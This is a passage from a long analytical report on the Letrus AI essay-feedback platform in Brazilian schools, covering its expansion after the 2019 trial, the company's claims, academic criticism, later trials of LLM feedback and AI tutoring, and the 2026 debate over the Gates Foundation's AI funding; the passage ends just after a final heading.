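The real effect could be higher than this if the students who stopped submitting were mainly those who would have gained little anyway. Students who never submit may also benefit when a teacher goes over the class's common mistakes. The effect could be lower if the remaining students also wrote fewer essays each, or if teachers looked less closely at the results once the platform had become routine.

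The statewide programme included schools with poorer internet access, which the trial had left out, and this may partly explain the drop. But unless enrolment had changed a great deal, use had also fallen in the trial schools by 2022. Those schools had about 19,500 final-year students, or roughly 70% of the 28,000 enrolled statewide in 2024. If 75% to 80% of them had continued to submit essays and nobody at any other school had submitted one, the state's average would still have been 52% to 56%, compared with the actual 2022 average of 50%.

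J-PAL mentions that students lost access to school infrastructure during the pandemic, a serious problem for a programme that relied on school computers. The trial schools had also started with new notebooks and introductory sessions from Letrus staff. A state that buys only the licences may not get as many students to write.

The software has also changed. In *Agenciamento e autoria na escrita mediada por inteligência artificial*, Tessinari de Abreu and Bomfante dos Santos describe the Letrus platform in Espírito Santo's schools as based on large language models. It may give better advice than the ready-made comments used in 2019, but the trial did not measure how much students learn from it.

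### Six more states

According to J-PAL, Letrus cites the trial when it approaches other state governments. Mato Grosso do Sul and Alagoas adopted the platform in some schools in 2021, and Paraíba and Pará followed in 2022, all with support from foundations. In 2024 Letrus reached agreements directly with Mato Grosso and Goiás.

The foundation support makes adoption weaker evidence that the trial persuaded governments, because a government risks little by accepting a product that a charity pays for. The 2024 agreements are better evidence that states valued the platform, though J-PAL does not give their prices or say how much the trial influenced the states' decisions.

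Some public schools outside Espírito Santo began adopting the tool before the results were public. Diretoria de Ensino Sul 1's *Plataforma Letrus e Convite para a 2ª Formação* (2020), a notice from a school district in São Paulo, announced on 4 August 2020 that the district had finished registering its final-year Portuguese teachers on the platform. The district had first told schools about the partnership in June, five months before the working paper appeared.

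Mato Grosso's Letrus program differs in several ways from the one the economists tested. Casagrande and Santos, in *Parceria público-privada e a aquisição de plataformas digitais*, examined official documents on five digital platforms in the state's schools. Letrus is used there in the last years of lower secondary school as well as in upper secondary, so some users are several years younger than the students in the trial. It offers writing tasks in various genres and has an AI assistant, Cícero, that prompts students to practise particular competencies. Teachers could take a 14-hour course on the platform in 2024 and later a 20-hour online one, whereas the introductions in Espírito Santo lasted two hours.

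More training might make the programme more effective, and younger students have more time to benefit from it. But the trial does not show whether a 14-year-old learns to write a better story or news report with the platform.

Investors also helped Letrus expand. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved an equity project in the company on 16 December 2022, at a total cost of US$6 million, according to the bank's project entry, *Letrus*. The project aimed partly to speed up sales to governments for use in public schools. The bank therefore has a financial interest in the company as well as a development aim.

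In September 2026 Letrus said it had reached 1.2 million students, in every Brazilian state, and assessed more than 7.5 million texts (Startupi, *Edtech Letrus atinge 1,2 milhão de estudantes e projeta consolidação no letramento*, 2026). Its website gave a total of 180,000 students when the critics in Revista da Abralin consulted it in September 2023. Both numbers are running totals and do not show how many students use the platform in a given year. The 2026 figures work out at about six texts per student over the company's whole history, whereas students in the trial submitted about four in a single school year.

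### What the company's claims rest on

Letrus told Startupi that the trial had reduced inequality between public- and private-school students by 9% in five months. That figure applies only to the gap in ENEM essay scores, not to the exam's other four tests.

According to a profile of Letrus on the website of ENETOSH, a European network for workplace safety education, students who used the platform for five months would rank second in Brazil on the essay, compared with eighth for the control students. Those six places are the same 17-point difference expressed as a ranking. When states' averages are close together, a small gain can move one past several others. The ranking also compares a selected group of larger and better-connected schools with other states.

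Owl Ventures' *Brazilian AI edtech Letrus raises US 7m*, an investor's announcement, calls the programme "academically approved" by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Fundação Getulio Vargas. Economists at the Fundação ran the trial, and ethics committees at both institutions approved the research. Such committees judge whether a study treats its participants properly and do not endorse the product being tested.

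Letrus also takes part of the credit for its partner states' ENEM results. It told Startupi that Espírito Santo had kept first place in the essay rankings and that Goiás and Mato Grosso had moved up in the last year. These rankings are much weaker evidence than the trial. A state's rank depends on every other state's results, so Mato Grosso could climb without improving if the states above it did worse. Espírito Santo was already first, so its rank could not have improved however well the platform worked.

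Average scores would be more informative than ranks, but they also reflect other things that happened in the state. According to Casagrande and Santos, Mato Grosso's students had a separate ENEM preparation programme with essay material, mock exams and Saturday classes. The state also uses Plurall, a learning platform whose supplier offers its own essay-marking service. If essay scores rose, nobody could tell from the average which of these had helped.

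Comparing Mato Grosso's change with that of other states would rule out some explanations. If its average rose by 25 points while the average in states without Letrus rose by 15, an easier topic or more generous marking could not explain the extra 10 points, because either would affect all states. The Saturday classes or a change in which students sat the exam still could. With only a few states to compare, one unusual year in one of them could also produce a difference of that size. The 2019 trial largely avoided these problems by using a lottery to decide which schools got Letrus.

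### Objections from Brazilian researchers

The most developed criticism comes from researchers in language teaching. In the Revista da Abralin article, they object that Letrus called itself a literacy programme although it marked only ENEM essays in Mato Grosso do Sul's public schools in 2021. They see literacy as a range of social practices that includes communicating through speech, images and online posts. They also point out that teachers can skip the rewriting exercises. Students in those classes receive a judgement on each finished essay but don't use it to revise.

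Sedu could defend the programme in Espírito Santo by replying that it wanted better ENEM essays and got them, but that would not justify the word "literacy". The platform has since become broader. *O papel do letramento digital e o uso da plataforma Letrus*, by Panta and Canam, describes schools in Mato Grosso using it for reading, writing and rewriting in several genres.

Tessinari de Abreu and Bomfante dos Santos, of the Federal University of Espírito Santo, ask whether students' texts are still their own when software sets the standard. They accept that automated feedback can improve students' writing but worry that it will make their texts more uniform. Their article mainly sets out a theory and a research plan. They intend to observe final-year classes in the state and have students keep diaries of the choices they make while writing. Unlike exam scores, the diaries could show whether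 students write to suit their argument or the platform's counts.

Casagrande and Santos are more concerned with who controls public education. They argue that Mato Grosso's purchases may amount to privatization in a broad sense, because the state pays companies to take over parts of teaching, comes to depend on their technology and lets them influence how teachers are trained. They note that the purchases are not legally public-private partnerships, a term Brazilian law reserves for certain kinds of concession. They also warn that buying platforms can hide a lack of investment in the public system.

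In *Letrus e a inteligência artificial*, Valerio and Cunha conclude that the platform helps students become independent and critical writers, provided that teachers guide its use. They observed no classes and relied on Letrus's own materials and earlier literature about writing.

The trial offers a better reply on one point, since students with the platform discussed more essays with their teachers. This does not settle whether a state should depend on one company for a core part of the curriculum. Schools have long bought textbooks from private publishers, but they can keep using the books after they stop paying. A state that cancels an online platform may lose the exercises, the marking and the record of students' progress together.

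Unlike textbooks, the platform stores students' names, marks and essays, including what teenagers have written about difficult social problems. Casagrande and Santos warn that companies often collect educational data without enough transparency, but do not document any misuse by Letrus. Raising exam scores does not resolve this concern. A state can address it by specifying in the contract who may read the essays, how long the company may keep them and whether it may use them to train commercial software.

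### The planned trial in Ceará

The 2019 trial did not measure outcomes beyond exam scores. Letrus obtained a US$970,000 grant from the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) to find out whether the platform affects university enrolment and employment, according to USAID's *Development Innovation Ventures Newsletter*. The grant was a second-stage award from the agency's Development Innovation Ventures programme, which made small grants for pilots and larger ones for projects with more evidence. Second-stage awards were worth up to US$1.5 million and could pay for impact evaluations, market testing or expansion after a successful pilot, according to USAID's *Development Innovation Ventures 2024 Awardees* (2024). Letrus is not among that year's 30 new awards, so USAID probably approved the grant earlier.

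The new trial was planned for the northeastern state of Ceará from 2024 to 2026. J-PAL reported that about 100,000 students would receive the programme and that it would cover all three years of upper secondary school. The trial would have tested whether students gain more when they start earlier and whether higher essay scores lead to more university places.

The US government closed USAID in 2025, partway through the period planned for the trial. It is unclear how much of the grant Letrus had received by then, or whether the trial went ahead in any form.

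The Inter-American Development Bank may be a second source of funding. IDB's *Testing and Scaling an Artificial Intelligence-Based Functional Literacy Program* describes a randomized trial of Letrus with about 70,000 students in Brazilian public schools, at a total cost of US$600,000. Its title nearly matches that of the USAID project, so the IDB project may be a contribution to the Ceará trial or a smaller replacement for it. The entry lists the project as still in preparation and does not give a state or an approval date.

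Even a trial that had started on time would have produced little employment data by December 2026. Students who began upper secondary school in 2024 are only now finishing it. Those who were in their final year in 2024 could have entered university in 2025, but most would not have graduated yet.

The students from the 2019 trial could provide an earlier answer. Nearly all of those in the control schools had left school before Sedu extended the platform to the whole state, so the two original groups can still be compared. Sedu has records that identify the trial's students, which researchers could in principle match with university enrolment. But the platform raised a candidate's overall ENEM average by only about 3 points, so the effect on enrolment is likely to be small, and 19,000 students may be too few to detect it.

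## 2023 to 2026: later evidence on AI feedback and tutoring

The software in the 2019 trial chose its comments from a prewritten bank. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new comment for each essay. Letrus's platform in Espírito Santo now reportedly uses such models, but no published trial has compared the two versions. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other tools, and in some of them students learned less with AI than without it.

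### Comments written for a particular essay

FeedbackWriter displays a stock comment and a machine-written one side by side, which makes the technical change easy to see. Lu, Ju and colleagues built it for an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan and describe it in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026). The instructors supplied a list of points that each essay should cover. For each point, OpenAI's model GPT-4o finds the sentences where the student tries to address it, assesses whether they do so fully and correctly, and drafts a comment. If the point is missing, the comment has to be a hint or a question that doesn't give away the answer.

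One student, for example, proposed a tax to correct a market failure but didn't discuss how large it should be. The AI generated a question about how to determine the efficient size of the tax and why that matters. A teaching assistant without AI, commenting on the same point, only reminded a student to expand on a well-reasoned solution, advice that would suit almost any essay. Letrus's ready-made comments in 2019 were more like that reminder.

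Comments written by a language model can also be wrong in ways that stock comments can't, such as misstating a fact or marking an argument as missing when it is there. Someone has at least read a stock comment before students see it. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who did not know who had written the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'.

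Developers can reduce these errors by giving the model more context. In Michigan, teaching assistants who knew the course understood what a "thorough welfare analysis" meant, but the researchers had to explain it to the model. Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) studied a tool called CyberScholar in *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics*. The tool finds relevant passages in the teacher's own criteria and class materials and gives them to the model along with the essay. The 143 students, in five American schools, liked the quick comments but noticed that the tool's ratings were inconsistent. The researchers did not measure whether students learned more. Such tools should suit ENEM fairly well, because Inep publishes detailed criteria for all five competencies.

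### How well language models grade ENEM essays

Barbosa and Mauá tested 15 models on ENEM-style practice essays, using topics that the model had not been trained on. A platform that sets new topics every year needs software that can grade essays on them. The models included two older methods that use hand-designed features, nine language models that they trained on graded essays, and three large general-purpose models that received only instructions. The table gives agreement with expert graders as quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

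| Competency | Two experts with each other | Best feature-based method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal written Portuguese | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 2. Understanding the topic | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 3. Building the argument | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 4. Cohesion | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5. Policy proposal | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

On four competencies, the best language model agreed with the experts more closely than they agreed with each other, and on the policy proposal it agreed about as closely. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' performance, because the last column shows the best of many configurations for each competency, and no single model was best on all of them. A model can also score between the two graders, which neither grader can do. The rounded average of the two experts' marks, which Barbosa and Mauá treat as the ceiling, reached 0.81 to 0.90.

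Barbosa and Mauá conclude that the models come close to human graders on the mechanical competencies but fall well short on the rest, including argument. Their figures don't support this for argument, where the best model was 0.15 below the ceiling, a smaller gap than for formal Portuguese (0.16) or cohesion (0.21). The gaps were widest for the policy proposal (0.27) and understanding the topic (0.29). Giving a model the essay topic and its introductory texts helped it grade argument but did little for grammar and cohesion.

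The older methods graded the policy proposal very poorly, scoring only 0.12, yet students in Espírito Santo gained most on this competency in 2019. If the software used that year was similarly weak at judging proposals, students can learn from a tool that grades them badly, and more accurate grading may not bring much larger gains.

Other tests of language models give mixed results. In *Avaliação de Correções de Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Processo de Escrita*, ChatGPT and Gemini graded 338 ENEM-style essays from the Brazilian website UOL on two competencies. Both performed unsatisfactorily, and their marks changed with the wording of the instructions. The human marks may be part of the problem. Barbosa and Mauá's two experts agreed poorly with the marks that the essays in that study had previously received on the web, at 0.39 and 0.49 on the total, and no grader can agree closely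 with erratic marks. Results were better in Estonia. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) covers trial exam essays from two full national cohorts, and the automatic scores tended to fall within the range of the human panel's.

The general-purpose models in the Brazilian comparison, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models may grade better, but the one direct check here shows little progress. Lu and colleagues compared three models with one expert's judgments of 60 economics essays. GPT-4o agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time, GPT-5 85.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 85.7%. The expert's own inconsistencies may limit how closely any model can match those judgments.

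Grading essays is also easier than commenting on them. In *Which Feedback Is More Effective?*, Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 450 feedback texts, 15 for each of 30 essays, following different ideas from research on feedback. Five teachers rated the texts. Their preferences depended strongly on their own backgrounds in giving feedback, and no kind of comment was rated best overall.

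Teachers' ratings may not predict what students find useful, either. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, collected over 20,000 drafts from nearly 2,000 university students of English and found that experienced teachers' ratings of the AI's corrections matched the students' opinions poorly. Students' opinions are no substitute for testing what they write afterwards. In the Letrus trial, students preferred the human graders' comments but did not write measurably better essays with them.

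### Trials of AI feedback on writing

AI comments help students revise an essay. There is much less evidence that they improve the next one.

In a German trial that Meyer and colleagues published in 2024, 459 Grade 10 students wrote an argumentative essay in English. Some revised it using comments from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the rest revised without comments. All then wrote a second essay on a different topic. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), the comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations. On the second essay the difference was 0.13 (p = 0.259), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.36. That range includes both zero and the 0.09 that Ferman and colleagues found in Brazil. The German students also received only one round of comments in a single lesson, much less than the Brazilian students, who wrote five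 essays over a school year.

The Letrus trial could not separate the effect of the feedback's speed from that of its quality. A later trial by Meyer and colleagues, summarized in a November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, tested the effect of speed. In it, 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 received comments on their English essays from teachers, from GPT-4 immediately, or from GPT-4 after the same delay as the teachers' comments. Students found the immediate comments more useful and motivating, but they did not spend longer revising or change more of their text. Neither the revisions nor the later essays differed significantly between the groups.

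This is some evidence against Sedu's argument that quick feedback matters, at least for the quality of students' writing. It also fits the Letrus result for human graders, though neither trial proves that people and software did equally well.

The FeedbackWriter trial, which ran from January to April 2025, left teaching assistants in charge of the final comments. It included 354 students and 11 assistants, each responsible for one section of the course. Researchers randomly chose which assistants would see the AI's suggestions for the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. The assistants could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, and the box for the final comment was empty by default so that they wouldn't just approve the AI's version without reviewing it. That precaution seems sensible, because *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*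 (2026) reports that teachers often leave AI comments unedited and mostly shorten or reframe the ones they change.

Assistants with the AI's suggestions wrote 286 words of comments per essay, compared with 157 without them, in about the same time. Their students' scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision, while the other students' scores rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for first-draft scores and other differences, Lu and colleagues put the advantage at 5 percentage points, which they report as 0.50 standard deviations. But scores on the revised drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, which would make the advantage 0.29 standard deviations. They may have divided by the smaller spread that remained after the adjustments.

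A bigger concern is that the researchers had GPT-4o score the drafts with the same checklist it had used to suggest comments, so students who followed its suggestions were likely to satisfy the checklist. The expert's check of 60 essays suggests that the scores were reasonable overall, but it could have missed a modest bias in favour of the AI group.

The advantage disappeared on the test that followed, which people marked without knowing which kind of comments each student had received. The AI group scored 0.7 percentage points lower after adjustments, with a 95% interval from about −2 to just under +1. This estimate holds the quality of the revision constant, so it leaves out whatever students learned by revising better. By the paper's figures, including that learning would add only about half a point.

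Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since revising an essay gave them essentially one chance to work on each point. In Espírito Santo, students practised the same five competencies on five different topics before the exam. The extra practice may be one reason students improved on a new essay after receiving the older, cruder comments in Brazil but not after receiving the better ones in Michigan.

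Researchers have also studied Coursemojo, an AI tool, for longer periods in American schools. It asks sixth-grade students questions about their reading and comments on their writing during English lessons. Walker and colleagues include two studies of it, with 2,045 students in 12 schools and 2,771 in 13. Its users scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state reading test and 10.5 points higher on the Texas one, though the Texas students did no better on another standardized test. Schools were not randomly assigned to use Coursemojo, so those that chose it may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

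Only one of these experiments compared older software directly with a language model. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a 2025 trial with 150 Chinese university students found that those using ChatGPT had significantly higher writing scores than those using automated writing evaluation or those in a control group. This suggests that the newer technology could do better than the 2019 version of Letrus, but one small trial with university students is not enough to estimate by how much.

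The trial that could have given Brazilian governments the most evidence on younger students has no public results. Barbosa and Ponti (2023) registered it as *Impact of introducing AI technology on students' writing skills*, an experiment with 43 primary schools and about 3,200 sixth-grade students in the poor northeastern state of Alagoas. (Rafael Barbosa is not the Barbosa who tested the grading models.) Teachers in 22 schools would have three months' access to a platform that analyzed students' uploaded texts for formal language, cohesion, coherence with the topic and type of text, while the other 21 schools served as the control group. The intervention was due to end in June 2023, but the registry entry dates from that April and still lists the trial as in development.

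Barbosa and Ponti planned to score the students' writing with an AI system trained on nearly 700,000 similar essays. If the results are published, any gain might partly reflect writing habits that this kind of software rewards.

### AI tutors that lowered scores or made no difference

At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors offered an AI tutor got lower grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The tutor was a GPT-4o chatbot inside the course website that drew on materials the instructor had selected. The researchers grouped identical or similar courses and randomly chose which instructors in each group would have the tutor.

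Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate is less certain (p < 0.10). Recorded participation, which includes quizzes, assignments and discussions, also fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the number of days students were active on the course website fell by 0.51. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. With only 30 instructors, a few strict or generous graders could have affected the estimates, but the drop in participation is hard to dismiss.

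The Maryland trial is weak evidence about feedback tools, because only 0.7% of students' requests to the tutor were for feedback on their own work. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions. The trial is still a warning about adding AI to a course and letting students decide how to use it.

The best-known negative result comes from mathematics lessons in Türkiye, where Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with about 1,000 high-school students. According to Walker and colleagues, students practised in four 90-minute sessions during one semester. Those with a standard chatbot got better marks during practice but did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without AI. The likely reason, according to Bailey (2026) in *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, is that students asked for answers, copied them and moved on. Another group used a version with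 guidance from teachers that offered hints and withheld answers, which largely removed the harm. The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and got wide coverage under headlines such as *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

The losses look even larger among students who started using AI on their own. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students took up AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on high school entrance exams and by 24% on university entrance exams.

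Students in China were not randomly assigned to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores among students who started using it at different times. This removes fixed differences between students, but it does not rule out that some turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. Still, better homework and worse exams are what one would expect if students were using AI to do their homework.

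AI can also fail to help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice program in American middle schools. The sample was 6,997 students in 20 schools, according to Walker and colleagues. The tutor slowed students down, so they answered fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. It helped with one type of practised question, and only when students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on.

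Giving a chatbot to teachers can also harm students. In a trial in Türkiye with 193 teachers and 2,816 students, which Walker and colleagues also review, teachers used a chatbot mainly to produce teaching materials and made few changes to them. Average exam scores did not change, but students' motivation and confidence fell, and scores dropped in the classes of weaker teachers.

### What separates helpful uses from harmful ones

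David Deming, a Harvard economist, began 2026 as a sceptic about AI in education and became more optimistic as new trials came out. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he reviews 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, and counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. He thinks it is harmful for students to let AI think and write for them, but that they can benefit greatly from it as a tutor and critic if they do their own thinking first. He argues that the usual situation in schools, where AI is either accepted without guidance or banned without enforcement, is the worst of all.

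A count like this gives a trial with 50 students the same weight as one with 5,000, and it mixes effects on assisted work with effects on later exams. The studies also vary in quality. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* cites a 2025 paper on ChatGPT's effects that its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted over concerns about its integrity. Walker and colleagues were stricter than most. Of the 97 recent studies their team examined closely, 32 met their standard. Adding studies from an earlier review brought the total to 52, including the Letrus trial, though the software it tested was not generative AI.

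Deming also asks whether unfavourable results are going unpublished. He could confirm that researchers had registered 14 of the 75 studies in advance. Of these, 9 (64%) were positive, compared with 65% of all 75, and he takes the similarity as a sign that publication bias is not serious. The test is weak, partly because with only 14 studies the 95% interval around 64% runs from about 35% to 87%. More importantly, he could count only registered studies that had released results, which excludes trials like the one in Alagoas, whose registration is public but whose results are not.

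The distinction between doing students' work for them and helping them with it is better supported than the count. It is consistent with the Turkish mathematics trial, where the same model did harm when it gave answers but little or none when it gave hints. An American trial with 211 undergraduates, which Walker and colleagues review, found a similar pattern in writing. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but the improvement disappeared when they later wrote without it. Gains lasted longer among those who used AI to explain the subject. However, students chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

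Deming's advice to think first and turn to AI afterwards has less support. Several trials have varied when help arrives or how quickly it gives the answer. All of these measured what students could do afterwards:

| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 334 university students, Germany | AI tutor from the start, or only after a period of reading alone | 0.21 SD higher with the tutor from the start |
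| 97 graduate students, United States | AI hints on request, or only after the student's own attempt | No significant difference |
| 105 university students, Spain | Unrestricted AI, or AI at moments that an algorithm chose | Higher with chosen moments, but no better than without AI |
| 199 college students, United States | Immediate answers with explanations, or encouragement and hints first | Higher with immediate answers |

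The German result comes from Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*. Their students were preparing for an exam and would be paid for good results, which may have kept them from using the tutor lazily. The other three results are in Walker and colleagues' review. Together they suggest that whether help comes before or after the work matters less than whether students still have to do the thinking. A student who reads an explanation before trying a problem may learn from it, but one who copies the answer probably won't.

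These experiments mostly concerned understanding new material. Essay feedback is different because it can only come after the student has written something. A tool that only comments on finished work therefore leaves the writing to the student, whether or not its designers had a theory about when to give help.

The benefit of a tool also depends on how much students use it. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned students in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during existing remedial lessons. The tutor coached them without giving answers. Over two years, the assigned students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, close to the Letrus effect. A full year of active participation would have raised scores by about 0.14 standard deviations, so the researchers see low engagement as the main limit. *Access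 is Not Enough* (2026) covers two trials of an AI reading platform for younger children. Nearly half of those working independently never opened it, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

The largest gain in Deming's account came from teacher-led lessons. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 worked in pairs with Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to standard teaching. Google helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained more. Similarly, the weakest quarter of students in Espírito Santo seemed to gain least.

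### Does the 2019 result carry over?

On each of these points, Letrus in 2019 resembled the tools that helped. Students wrote a whole essay before they saw a score or comment, and the software could not write it for them. Teachers of Portuguese assigned the essays and gave lesson time to them, and far more students took part than used the AI reading platform on their own. Students with Letrus also practised more, whereas those with the Maryland tutor took part less in their courses. The Letrus students wrote the ENEM essay by hand without AI, so their gain had to reflect what they could do themselves.

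A version of Letrus with a language model could keep all of this. If it does, it is reasonable to expect a gain of roughly the same size, but not a much larger one. The newer models mainly offer better comments, but paid graders offered those too in 2019, with no clear benefit to scores. In Michigan, more detailed comments improved students' revisions but not their results on the later test. Students might benefit more if they had to rewrite their essays after reading the comments.

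The biggest change since 2019 is that a student in Espírito Santo can now ask a free chatbot for an essay on hunger in Brazil and paste it into Letrus, which would then comment on work the student never did. Teachers can prevent much of this by having classes write at school under supervision, as many did in 2019, but a state that lets students complete the exercises at home would be trusting them not to use a chatbot.

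Students without Letrus now have chatbots too, so in a new trial teachers would no longer be the control group's only possible source of comments on essays. Letrus would add less if control students used chatbots to get advice on their drafts. But if they used chatbots to avoid writing, as the Chinese results suggest many might, a platform that got students to write five essays of their own could have a larger effect than it did in 2019.

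## The 2026 dispute over testing before buying

On 14 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend at least US$1 billion over two years on widening access to AI, including about $400 million for education. Seven weeks later, Vota (2026) used the Letrus trial to argue that the foundation was wrong to commit money before testing, in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* Wayan Vota writes for ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, which had twice described Letrus as a success.

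### What the foundation pledged

The press release, reprinted as allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026), allots about 40% of the money to education, about 40% to health care, 10% to agriculture, and 10% to shared needs such as datasets in languages that AI tools handle badly. The education money will go to AI tutoring and teaching tools, in the United States and abroad, through partners that already do such work and want to expand it. The release does not name any education products, give results for any, or mention trials.

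Some of the $400 million may not go to schools. In the Gates Foundation's July 2026 strategy, *The next chapter of our U.S. education work*, Allan Golston, then head of its American programme, also plans to fund college advising and redesigned first-year college courses.

In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), its annual review of global development, Bill Gates argues for acting now because AI could either narrow the gap between rich and poor or widen it. The report warns that companies left to the market will design AI for the richest people. The foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) says that decisions in the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits. As Vota quotes him, Gates accepts that many tools are "still in pilot mode" but thinks they could move from pilot to wide use much faster than earlier technologies did. He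 expects the most promising tools to be in broad use within three years.

Software spreads more easily than most earlier technologies because another copy costs almost nothing, but getting classes to use it takes longer. When Letrus went statewide in Espírito Santo, a much smaller share of students submitted essays than in the trial.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told the news site GeekWire that the education work was "still on a relatively small scale", according to Vota. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Suzman expects the $1 billion to grow. The education work is small by the standards of American school technology. The United States spent $30 billion on replacing textbooks with laptops, according to *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* (Lake, 2026), and the foundation's $400 million pledge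 is a little over 1% of that.

The foundation agrees with much of what its critics say about evidence. In the July strategy, Golston complains that schools have adopted too many tools without evidence that they work, promises a higher standard and says the foundation is not betting on any single product. A spokesperson told Lake that the foundation would test tools in schools with many low-income students, train the teachers, and have independent researchers evaluate the results before any expansion. If it does all this, it will be doing roughly what Sedu did in 2019. But the spokesperson did not say what kind of evaluation the foundation had in mind, which could be anything from a teacher survey to a trial that assigns schools by lottery, or whether a poor result would end a tool's funding.

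The type of evaluation matters, as one of the Gates Foundation's own success stories shows. In an article about schools in Newark, New Jersey, the foundation reports that students who master ten new skills on the learning platform Khan Academy score, on average, one point higher on the state mathematics test. Students who master more skills are probably more motivated or better taught, so the extra point may have little to do with the platform. The Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low is much better evidence because it randomly assigned students to the platform.

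### Vota's case

Vota argues that Espírito Santo let economists assign the tool by lottery and bought it for every final-year student only after the result was known. He says the Gates Foundation, by contrast, has committed its money before the tools in its Goalkeepers Report have any comparable result. Vota, who has covered education technology for two decades, writes that in his experience funders who try to shorten the process of moving from pilot to wide use end up skipping it.

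He gives the correct order of events for the statewide programme, though the date of the state's first payment is unclear. He credits Brazil in his headline, but the federal government neither ran the trial nor bought the software.

The comparison is less fair to the foundation in another respect, because Sedu was a government choosing a product for its own schools, while the foundation is a charity paying other organisations to develop and spread theirs. Two charities, the Lemann Foundation and Google.org, likewise supported the Letrus programme and its trial before anyone knew whether the tool worked. Somebody has to pay to develop a tool before it can be tested. If the Gates money goes into development and trials, the foundation is doing what those two charities did in 2019. Vota's criticism applies if the money mainly puts untested tools into more schools. The press release suggests it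 will, since it refers to scaling up partners' work, but the spokesperson's assurances suggest otherwise.

Vota writes that his earlier praise, in posts of May 2025 and January 2026, relied on J-PAL's summaries. He says the primary source is the working paper and that he found no peer-reviewed version. He still considers it the strongest study of AI in classrooms that he knows of from a middle-income country. He reports that in the paper's February 2021 version, the economists compare their effect of 0.094 standard deviations with a median of about 0.05 for programmes aimed at final-year secondary students. This is a more favourable benchmark than the median of 0.10 that Evans and Yuan found across all ages in low- and middle-income countries.

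Summaries of the trial can mislead people who rely on them. ICTworks' May 2025 post, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Writing Skills for Brazilian Students*, is an edited version of J-PAL's text. It calls the AI-only feedback "just as effective" as feedback with human graders, but the trial was far too imprecise to show that. J-PAL also goes beyond the trial on its page for policymakers, where it writes that Espírito Santo rose from 11th to first place in national writing rankings after adopting the tool, and that the results led to a nationwide expansion. The ranking claim has no control group, and the expansion consists of separate arrangements with individual states. An official who relied on that page would have a higher opinion of Letrus than the working paper justifies.

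### Did the trial miss the weakest students?

Under a heading which says that the trial missed the weakest students, Vota points out that Sedu chose schools by their readiness for online technology. His figures for broadband and rural schools match the paper's, and they understate the problem, because the statewide averages include the trial schools themselves. If the paper's figures are simple averages across schools, the average 2018 essay score in the 98 schools left out was:

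(276 × 457 − 178 × 476) ÷ 98 ≈ 422

That is 54 points below the trial schools, a gap more than three times the platform's effect. By the same method, only about 56% of the excluded schools had broadband, compared with 93% of the trial schools. The trial did leave out the schools where students wrote worst and where an online tool would have been hardest to use.

Vota is right about the weakest schools, but the trial does not show that the tool fails the weakest students. Weak students in the trial schools took part, and although the lowest quarter seemed to gain less than their classmates, the difference could easily be due to chance.

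### Arguments for moving quickly

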